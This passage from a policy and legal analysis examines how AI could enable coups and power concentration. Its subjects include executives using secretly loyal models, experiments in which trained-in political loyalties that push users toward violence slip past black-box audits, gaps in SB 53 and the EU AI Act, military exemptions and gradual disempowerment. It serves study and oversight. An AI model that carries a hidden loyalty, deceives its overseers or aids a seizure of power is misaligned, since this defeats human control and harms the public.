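The company sells these models to ministries and the armed forces, where officers come to rely on them for advice. During a political crisis, officers who consult any copy are told that a takeover by the executive has broad support and that resistance is pointless. Coups have often succeeded by making success look inevitable, and this one does so without any shots being fired. In a more violent version, the company builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the executive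 has the robots make an army of small drones to attack military and government leaders.

Outsiders might not notice any of the early steps. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a company could make very rapid progress through better software alone, without buying the extra hardware that has so far alerted outsiders to large advances.

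They illustrate the possible speed by supposing that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that AI researchers raise this to nine times. A normal year's progress would then take six months, because the square root of 9 is 3. The calculation assumes the speed-up rather than showing that it will happen, but it shows how quickly a lead could grow if it did.

Stix and colleagues also describe an executive who does not initially plan to seize power. The executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model, and they gradually move from using it for legitimate work to using it for personal ends. Corporate abuse normally requires other people and leaves a paper trail, but an AI system could do much of the work without either. A company could even gain political power unintentionally if a government came to depend on its systems for critical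 decisions.

### Whether restricted releases add to the risk

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

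Glasswing can look like the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, because one company chose who received a powerful offensive tool and therefore whose systems got protection first. Good intentions at the time do not fully remove this concern, since some leaders might consider seizing power only once they were able to.

The defence of Glasswing is that a general release would have given the same tool to criminals and hostile states. Forethought's own recommendations partly support this argument. They include using powerful cyber capabilities, under close monitoring by several people, to strengthen the defences of governments, AI companies and essential infrastructure before wide deployment. Where public release would be too dangerous, Forethought wants companies to share capabilities with several independent parties, including oversight bodies and the legislature. The restriction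 was fairly brief. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

Glasswing concentrated access to the model more than a general release would have, but less than keeping it inside Anthropic. For the risk of a coup, how widely access is shared matters less than whether outsiders can check what the company's own leaders could do with a copy that has no safeguards, and Glasswing gave its outside partners no obvious way to do that.

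SB 53 also requires more disclosure for a restricted release than for purely internal use. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and the act defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company would therefore have to publish a report if it gave a frontier model to partners so they could secure their own software, but not if it kept the model internal, however capable the model was.

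### The coup under the state definitions

Several elements of catastrophic risk are easy to establish here. The company is a covered developer if its model passes the computing threshold. "Use" includes internal use, and the model contributes materially to the takeover. A developer might dispute that the risk is foreseeable and material, but detailed published scenarios make that harder. In most versions of the case, the outcome depends on how much harm the takeover causes and whether it involves listed conduct. No court has ruled on such a case, so the results below are interpretations of the text.

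| Version of the coup | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage? | Conduct on the list? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodless, with a model that openly obeys the executive | No | No | No |
| Bloodless, with secretly loyal models inside the government | No | Probably | No |
| Drones kill more than 50 people; the executive approves each target | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
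| Drones kill more than 50 people; a frontier model chooses the targets | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| Secretly loyal military systems turn on the army and kill more than 50 people | Yes | Probably | Probably |

A bloodless coup would not meet the definition's harm threshold. Taking over a national treasury would not by itself cause a property loss of more than $1 billion, because the state would still own the money until somebody removed it. A stronger argument for meeting the threshold is that a coup planned as bloodless could turn violent. The definition concerns risks, so a material risk of more than 50 deaths would be enough even if nobody died.

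The list of covered conduct would still be an obstacle to applying these laws. A model that drafts propaganda and plans a takeover at the executive's request is not helping with a mass-casualty weapon, acting without human supervision, or disobeying its user.

The drone attack is harder to classify, because killing the officials would be murder if a human did it. The definition covers such conduct only if it happens without "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An executive who approves every target plainly supervises the attack, so the definition could leave it out. It would arguably still cover a less deliberate attack, in which the executive gives a single order and leaves the rest to the model. The definition also requires a frontier model to engage in the conduct, so a developer could dispute coverage if its frontier model only designed the drones and smaller models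 flew them.

### Whether a secretly loyal model "evades control"

A secretly loyal model serves the chief executive while deceiving the company's engineers, safety staff and board. SB 53 defines the developer as the person who trained the model, which here means the company. Whether the model is "evading the control of its frontier developer" therefore depends on whose control counts as the company's.

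The company's lawyers could argue that a company acts through its officers, so a model that obeys the chief executive also obeys the company. They could add that "evading" suggests a model acting on its own initiative, and that the Legislature was worried about loss of control, while in this case a person has firm control.

A chief executive has authority to act for the company, but an order that the executive hides from the board and gives for personal gain is hard to treat as the company's own. The argument for treating it as the executive's alone is strongest when the order breaks rules the board has adopted for the model, and weak when the board approved the order or the executive owns the whole company.

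The statute also covers evading the control of a *user*, which avoids most of this dispute. A ministry that runs the model is a user. If the model secretly works against the ministry's instructions, the natural reading is that it evades the ministry's control, whatever authority the executive has inside the company. Because the definition covers foreseeable risks, a developer would have to consider this possibility before supplying the model, provided the other elements were present.

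If staff found the model's loyalty before anyone was hurt, the company might have to report it as deception that subverts the developer's monitoring. There would again be an argument over whose control counts, and the deception would have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Inserting the loyalty might also be an unauthorised modification of the model's weights, but the company would have to report that only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

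### Experiments on detecting secret loyalties

These legal questions matter only if somebody can find the loyalty, which recent experiments suggest may be difficult. Earlier work showed that a hidden behaviour with a fixed trigger can survive safety training. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. Examining a model's internal workings could reveal the objectives, but asking the model directly had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

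Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When users expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged them to take extreme action, such as sabotage or political violence. The models otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

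In new test conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1 of 100 conversations when the researchers substituted a different politician, and in at most 2.5% when the user's views did not meet the condition. An ordinary user would therefore be unlikely to come across it.

Lamerton and Roger then tested the models as an outside auditor might, by talking to them without access to their internal workings. They varied how much the auditor knew and used five techniques, with 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. The detection rate was 0% when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when the auditor was told what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model served, the rate was between 0% and 17%,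 depending on the model and the technique.

An automated auditing tool called Petri did little better. When given the politician's identity and the activating condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. But the smallest model *without* a secret loyalty also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, so a positive result could be misleading.

An auditor of an AI company would have an obvious suspect in the chief executive. The experiment gives some support to testing suspects one at a time. When auditors already knew the activating condition, 18% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four alternatives. An auditor who didn't know the condition would have to try many combinations of suspects and conditions, and Lamerton and Roger conclude that an exhaustive search would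 take too many resources.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate how concerning random samples were. When harmful examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven samples rated most concerning were harmful. At 3.125%, one of three was. These counts are very small, but one correctly flagged example would be enough to start an investigation.

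The results do not transfer directly to a real coup. The test models were small, their loyalty was narrow, and auditors with access to a model's internal workings might do better. But an executive with a staff of AI researchers could train a model to have a subtler loyalty, and other research suggests that an attacker can design training data to escape this kind of check. The executive might also decide whether auditors see the training data. Forethought therefore recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code behind them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but does not require the developer to give them this access.

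### What California's internal duties reach

SB 53 has three sets of provisions that could expose part of an insider's plan, although none of them mentions coups.

A large developer's framework must cover internal use in general and describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Its quarterly summaries to Cal OES give the state some information about models that the public may never see. But the summaries cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company can leave out the risk of a bloodless coup. Cal OES must also limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public records law does not apply to them.

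The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording fits a secret loyalty well, because training a loyalty into a model modifies its weights. It would clearly apply to a rogue engineer, but whether it applies to a chief executive depends on who can authorise a change. If the framework requires two independent teams to approve every change, an executive who bypasses them breaks the framework and the company breaks the law. The same act may be authorised if the framework lets the chief executive approve changes alone.

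Whistleblower protection is the third. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it applies to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses one of two things:

1. a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety; or
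2. the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

Evidence of a planned bloodless coup would not meet the first condition, because there is no catastrophic risk. The second condition is more useful because it requires no danger. An employee who learned that the chief executive had altered a model in breach of the company's framework could report the breach, and the coup plan would probably come out in the investigation.

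The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. If the company retaliates and the employee shows that the report contributed to its decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

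Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. This exception would cover a report against a chief executive, but it does not expressly forbid anyone from telling the accused.

Most engineers, accountants and assistants are probably not covered employees, even though they might be the first to notice something wrong. They can still report suspected violations of law under Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. They would have more difficulty reporting conduct that is alarming but legal, which may include inserting a secret loyalty into a model. All these protections also depend on human employees, and an executive who has replaced the research staff with AI has removed most of the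 potential whistleblowers.

### The EU Code, and models that stay inside the company

European law comes closer to describing the scenario. The Code of Practice lists concentration of power and also "lawlessness", which the law firm BCLP identifies as a model propensity that can be a source of risk. A model could show this propensity by helping its user break the law, but it might not if it helped an executive gain power entirely through legal steps.

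A company could satisfy the first stage of the Code while barely discussing coups. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that mentions concentration of power once, in a list of examples that also includes economic security and non-human welfare.

The Code does more to address the means of taking power, because every signatory must assess the risks of harmful manipulation and cyber offence. Both can include acts that a person directs, so the Code would still cover them if the executive supervised the model, whereas supervision might take them outside the American conduct list. A signatory would therefore have to examine whether its model could mislead high-stakes decision-makers or help someone hack military systems, even if it never considered the risk of a coup.

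All of this assumes the EU rules apply to the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must carry out the Code's risk process whenever they make major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model on the EU market. An executive's private model might never reach such a decision.

Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Article 2 covers AI *systems* that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union, but for general-purpose *models* it refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo's most persuasive argument for coverage is that a model normally needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service,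 the model counts as placed on the market. On this argument, the Act would cover most serious internal uses.

The same recital exempts a model from the duties if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. This interpretation does not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

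A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, as excluding research aimed at products. He compares it to EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers build to study deception, but not a powerful model that designs the company's next product.

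These rules would probably cover the executive's model as long as it also helped build or run the company's products. The most worrying internal use for a coup, a separate model that only the executive used for political planning, is among the least certain to fall under the Act. That model would provide nothing to customers, so the Commission would have to show that it affected the rights of people in the Union. This could be difficult if the target was the United States government and the executive worked in California.

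### Whether existing law is enough

The main objection to adding coups to the frontier laws is that other laws already forbid them. Murder, computer hacking and rebellion are crimes whether or not AI is involved. A chief executive who secretly alters the company's products for personal gain breaches the duty of loyalty owed to the company, and the board can dismiss the executive. Antitrust law can stop a company from unlawfully acquiring or keeping a monopoly. SB 53 expressly leaves all these duties in place. A legislator might reasonably conclude that another prohibition would mostly add paperwork.

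But Forethought's argument suggests that these laws depend heavily on a plotter needing other people. Criminal law deters coups partly because a plotter has to recruit supporters, who may refuse or go to the police for fear of prison. The threat of prison does not deter AI workers. The federal crime of seditious conspiracy, one of the main ways to prosecute a plot before it succeeds, requires at least two people and a plan to use force. An executive who conspires only with AI systems may have no co-conspirator under the law, and a bloodless takeover may involve no force.

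Corporate and antitrust law have similar weaknesses. A board can dismiss an executive only if it learns of the plan and still has the power to act. Antitrust law generally does not punish a company for growing large through better products, and antitrust cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. If a coup succeeds, the new ruler may also control the prosecutors who would bring a case.

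The reply is strongest for the preparatory steps, several of which may be legal. A duty to log the executive's use of internal models, or to let independent auditors inspect training data, would apply before anyone had attempted a coup. The reply is weaker because frontier laws rely on companies to write and follow their own plans, and in this scenario the company's leader is the threat. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but still expects them to help, because removing them could alert others and because some leaders would act only if an easy opportunity arose. The yearly independent audit in Illinois depends less on the executive's good faith than most existing duties do, but it checks whether the company follows a framework that need not mention coups.

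## A government uses AI under the military and national-security exemptions

A head of government who wants to use AI to take or keep power has advantages that a company executive lacks. The government already commands the army, the police and the intelligence services, and the AI laws exempt much of what they do. The EU AI Act excludes military and national-security uses, and the three state laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, also has exclusions.

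### The exemptions clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the AI Act provides that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies, whether or not the use is lawful.

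Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a police force that uses a military system, even temporarily, must make it comply with the Act. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is also covered, although the army's own use of it is not. Because the Act covers police work but not intelligence work, a government has a reason to describe domestic surveillance as national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties on telecommunications companies, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly extends to private bodies, so the ruling may help less here.

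SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity only from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the model and its developer stay under the law. New York and Illinois copy this approach. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion among the exemptions that amendments added to the bill.

The state exclusion is broader than the European one in one respect, because it is not limited to defence. It also covers lawful use of a model by the tax or immigration authorities.

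The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. A security service that used AI to disable a parliament would violate that understanding, but the clause sets no penalty.

| | EU AI Act | State laws | Council of Europe convention |
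|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause excludes | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Risks from federal activity of any kind | National defence; national security at each state's option |
| Who benefits | Public and private bodies | The federal government | States that join the convention |
| Must the activity be lawful? | No | Yes | Expected for national security; no condition for defence |

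### A civilian model that an army later uses

Suppose a company trains a frontier model for businesses and releases it in Europe and the United States. A year later an army starts using the model to choose targets.

In the EU, most of the developer's duties still apply. The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while the duties on systemic risk apply to *models* on the EU market, including this one. The company must still evaluate the model, secure its weights and report serious incidents. The exclusion does remove the rules that would otherwise apply to the army's targeting system.

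It is less clear whether the company must assess the risks of the army's use. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "use" and has no exception for military use. The company could argue that the Act does not regulate armies and that the company has no right to learn what the army is doing. If the company trained a separate model only for the army, the model duties would still apply under the Act's literal wording, but the purpose of the exclusion suggests that they should not. The Commission is unlikely to test the question against a member state's army.

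In California, the company remains a frontier developer and must keep publishing its framework. If it supplies the US army with a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, but it may redact details to protect national security. Its assessments of catastrophic risk can leave out lawful federal uses.

Incident reports are a partial exception, because the law has a separate reporting test for loss of control. If the army's copy of the model escaped control and injured a soldier, the plain wording would require the developer to tell Cal OES, unless that strictly conflicted with a secrecy clause in the federal contract. The developer might also never hear about the injury.

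Many military uses would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. Lawfully killing an enemy soldier is not murder, and an officer who approves each strike provides human oversight. The exclusion matters more for autonomous cyberattacks by federal agencies, because the conduct list covers cyberattacks whether or not they would be crimes.

### The legal reasons for the exemptions

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU has only the powers that the treaties give it, so it could not have used the AI Act to direct a national intelligence service. Recital 24 of the Act adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. But the EU has rules on defence procurement, so it could arguably have kept some duties on private suppliers.

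In the United States, the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity stops states from regulating federal operations. In 1920, for example, the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require a postal worker to hold a state licence to drive a mail truck. States have more freedom to regulate federal contractors. Under the test from *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a state law is valid if it neither regulates the federal government directly nor discriminates against it or those it deals with. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington law that made workers' compensation easier to get only for federal contract workers at a nuclear site.

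Under this test, California could not prohibit the army from using a model, but it could probably require every large developer, regardless of its customers, to publish how it assesses severe risks. The exclusion therefore seems broader than the doctrine required. The Legislature had some reason to make it broader, because the federal government could argue that publishing assessments of its military operations would interfere with those operations.

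### Who decides what is "lawful"

An official who wants to carry out an operation may also control the legal advice about it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. In 2002, the office defined torture so narrowly that many brutal interrogation methods seemed lawful. It withdrew that opinion only in 2004, after it leaked. A February 2025 executive order forbids federal employees from advancing, in their official work, an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

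These opinions do not bind a court. An operation that the government calls lawful could still be unlawful, in which case SB 53 would not exclude the risk from it. But a court might not rule for years, or at all, because people often cannot prove that a secret programme affected them.

The developer has to decide whether to include the risk of unlawful federal use much earlier, when it writes its framework. Including it would mean publicly predicting that an important customer will break the law. If the developer relies on the government's assurances instead, it can argue that it acted in good faith. Most developers would probably leave the risk out.

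### AI in place of people who could refuse

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that one of the main checks on the executive branch is its own workforce. Soldiers and civil servants have good reasons to resist an unlawful order, because they must obey the law and uphold the Constitution, and they lack many of the legal protections that a president has. Completely obedient AI would remove this check, as it would for a company executive. It would also remove a limit on scale, because one corrupt official can do only so much damage, while one AI system could eventually do the work of a whole department.

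Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis as an example of the check working. Several military commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. It adds that large bureaucracies have always slowed leaders down, and that AI could remove this friction even if nobody attempts a coup.

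Some abuses might not require an unlawful order. LawAI imagines a system that combines data the government already holds lawfully with data it buys, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A government could use the system against its opponents but not its allies, and a defendant would struggle to prove selective prosecution. The harm would not meet the casualty or property thresholds in the state laws. If courts accepted each step as lawful, the federal exclusion would also apply.

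The human check is unreliable, since soldiers and officials have carried out many unlawful orders. AI may also be easier to audit than people, because, as Forethought points out, AI systems leave records of their reasoning and actions, which other AI systems could search for suspicious behaviour. But these records only help if someone outside the chain of command can see them. Making the systems more reliably obedient doesn't solve the problem either, because a well-aligned model serving a leader who stages a coup would help the leader succeed.

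### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can still try to limit a government's use of its model by contract when no statute does. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

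In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The ban also stopped defence contractors from doing even non-military business with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

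Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different statutes, and the results conflict. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

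The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

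On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

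The contract placed limits on the military that no AI statute imposed, and the government worked under them for more than a year. But they could constrain the government only while it needed this supplier. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ryan adds that because the work is classified, no independent body can publicly check whether the safeguards function. The supplier may be unable to check either, since government contracts often forbid it to keep data on how the customer uses the model.

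The Pentagon's position has some merit. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the restrictions added little except a private company's power to interpret them during a war, and voters cannot remove the company's chief executive as they can a president. However, this argument relies on existing law and policy to determine what the military may do, and the executive branch can change its own policy.

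In June 2026 Trump generalized the Pentagon's position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a national-security AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

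This protects troops from losing a system in the middle of an operation, and could also prevent company insiders from secretly altering a military model. The memorandum does not expressly forbid written limits on use, but it leaves a supplier without a technical way to enforce them. The appeals court's ruling adds to the pressure. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

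### The laws of war, defence directives and legislative oversight

Defenders of the exemptions can reply that the laws of war already govern military AI. These laws require commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbid attacks that would do excessive civilian harm. They apply to a strike planned by a model just as they do to artillery, and serious violations are war crimes. But they apply only in armed conflict, so they would not cover a peaceful seizure of power or the selective prosecution of political opponents.

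The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Forethought objects that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time, and that no specific rules cover the military's general-purpose models. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare in September (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), which increases the need for a settled definition.

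NSPM-11 shows how quickly a president can change such rules. It ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had prohibited agencies from removing human control over steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it creates no right enforceable in court and relies on the executive branch itself to decide what is unlawful.

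Statutes last longer, but they can leave gaps. The Posse Comitatus Act bars regular military forces from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The Insurrection Act is one such authorisation, and the ban does not cover civilian agencies. Congress also controls military spending and can question officials, but Forethought argues that legislatures often lack the access and technical capacity to oversee classified uses of AI.

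Courts may not make up for this, because they are reluctant to intervene in military decisions. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

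### Bills and proposals on government use

The dispute has prompted several bills in Congress. A bill Senator Adam Schiff announced in June 2026 would require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons, ban certain uses of AI with nuclear weapons, and add transparency and review requirements for the Pentagon. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Kelly, Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin have proposed related measures, and that many Democratic AI bills are unlikely to pass while Republicans control the government.

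Schiff's bill would write into statute a rule that the Pentagon can now change by itself. It would protect less against a leader who abuses the weapons, because the human in control might be that leader or someone loyal to them. The bill reportedly focuses on defence, so it would not stop the government from replacing prosecutors or domestic investigators with AI.

Forethought's proposals deal more directly with a leader who gives improper orders. They include limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and restricting where autonomous weapons can operate. Agencies would keep logs of their AI use as federal records, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. National-security whistleblowers would be free to speak to Congress. Forethought suggests attaching such measures to the defence and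 intelligence bills that Congress has to pass each year. It accepts that some rules could slow AI adoption and that democracies also have to withstand foreign competition.

LawAI proposes giving Congress an advance veto over some government uses of AI. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would then negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill to allow that deployment. The scheme would allow testing from the start, along with narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many officials. A new congressional office would supply technical expertise.

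LawAI thinks the most compelling objection is that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems for years. It answers that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress already makes detailed decisions about defence procurement. The scheme also faces other difficulties. A president could veto the law that creates it, and a friendly majority in Congress could approve whatever the president wanted. Any criminal case over an unapproved deployment would have to be brought by federal prosecutors, who answer to the president.

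Even so, under LawAI's scheme a company that wilfully helped with an illegal deployment would face penalties too. A supplier could therefore refuse to provide an unapproved system because federal law prohibited it, whereas Anthropic could rely only on its own terms in the February negotiations.

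## People hand decisions to AI gradually and no incident occurs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. Companies, public agencies and individuals each hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and no AI system has to rebel or seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the combined result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. The idea is new, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* but describes its own analysis as exploratory.

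### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

People influence institutions by voting, suing and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need human labour and thought. A government that wants tax revenue needs a population healthy and educated enough to earn taxable income, even if its ministers care little about voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has helped keep institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that AI could remove it.

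People influence what companies produce by spending their wages. Companies replace staff with AI when AI does the job for less, and a company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that switches. As wages shrink, ordinary people control a smaller share of spending, and more production goes to what AI-run businesses buy, such as chips and electricity. People might still be richer than they are today but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford necessities.

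Culture has depended on people too. Ideas spread through human minds, so beliefs that ruined or killed the people who held them have tended to die out. AI can write news, songs and political arguments, and it can keep lonely people company. Its output could spread by holding attention even if it does the audience no good. An ideology hostile to human interests could then survive without productive human followers.

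States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens leverage between elections. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought compares people who lose this leverage to people in oil-rich autocracies, whose rulers live on oil revenue and need little from them. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Hadshar expects countries like the United States to keep holding elections, but she imagines parties using biased AI systems to choose candidates, who then compete over the size of state handouts while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

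People can normally correct a failure in one of these systems by using another. Workers who lose income can vote for redistribution, and citizens whom the government ignores can go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these remedies at the same time. People without jobs cannot threaten to strike. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, they gain influence over the laws that govern them. And people who get their news and advice from AI may come to see each transfer of authority as an improvement.

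### A benefits agency over ten years

Suppose a US state agency handles taxes and benefits. It makes 2 million decisions a year and has 1,000 caseworkers who each work 1,600 hours, so it can spend an average of 48 minutes on each decision. It buys access to a frontier model to clear a backlog.

| Years | What the model does | What people do | Closest match in the state acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Drafts letters and case summaries | Decide every claim | None |
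| 3–4 | Recommends an outcome | Accept or change each recommendation | None, and people still supervise the model |
| 5–6 | Decides routine claims | Decide the claims that the model flags | Little human oversight, but no listed crime |
| 7–8 | Also decides first appeals | Hear second appeals | Demands for debts that do not exist resemble extortion |
| 9–10 | Also drafts eligibility rules and fraud checks | Approve the drafts | The agency cannot work without the model, but the model has evaded nobody |

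Each step is reasonable. Claimants wait days instead of months, and the model makes fewer mistakes than overworked caseworkers did. When staff retire, the agency saves money by not replacing them. By year 6 it has 100 caseworkers, who would have less than five minutes per decision if they tried to check every one. The 20 who remain in year 10 would have less than one minute. The agency loses the ability to do its work without AI, although nobody decides that it should.

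The model's developer is a covered developer throughout, and it could probably foresee that customers would come to depend on its product. But the scenario does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk in any year. The public's loss of influence over an agency is neither a casualty nor a property loss. Wrong refusals might contribute to deaths over the decade, but through many separate decisions rather than a single incident.

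The conduct list comes closest to applying from year 5, when the model starts deciding claims with no meaningful human oversight. But the unsupervised conduct must also be a cyberattack or a listed crime, and refusing a claim is neither. Demanding payment of a debt that does not exist is closer to a listed crime, because California's definition of extortion includes obtaining property "under color of official right". However, an official who honestly believes the claimant owes the money would not ordinarily be guilty of extortion.

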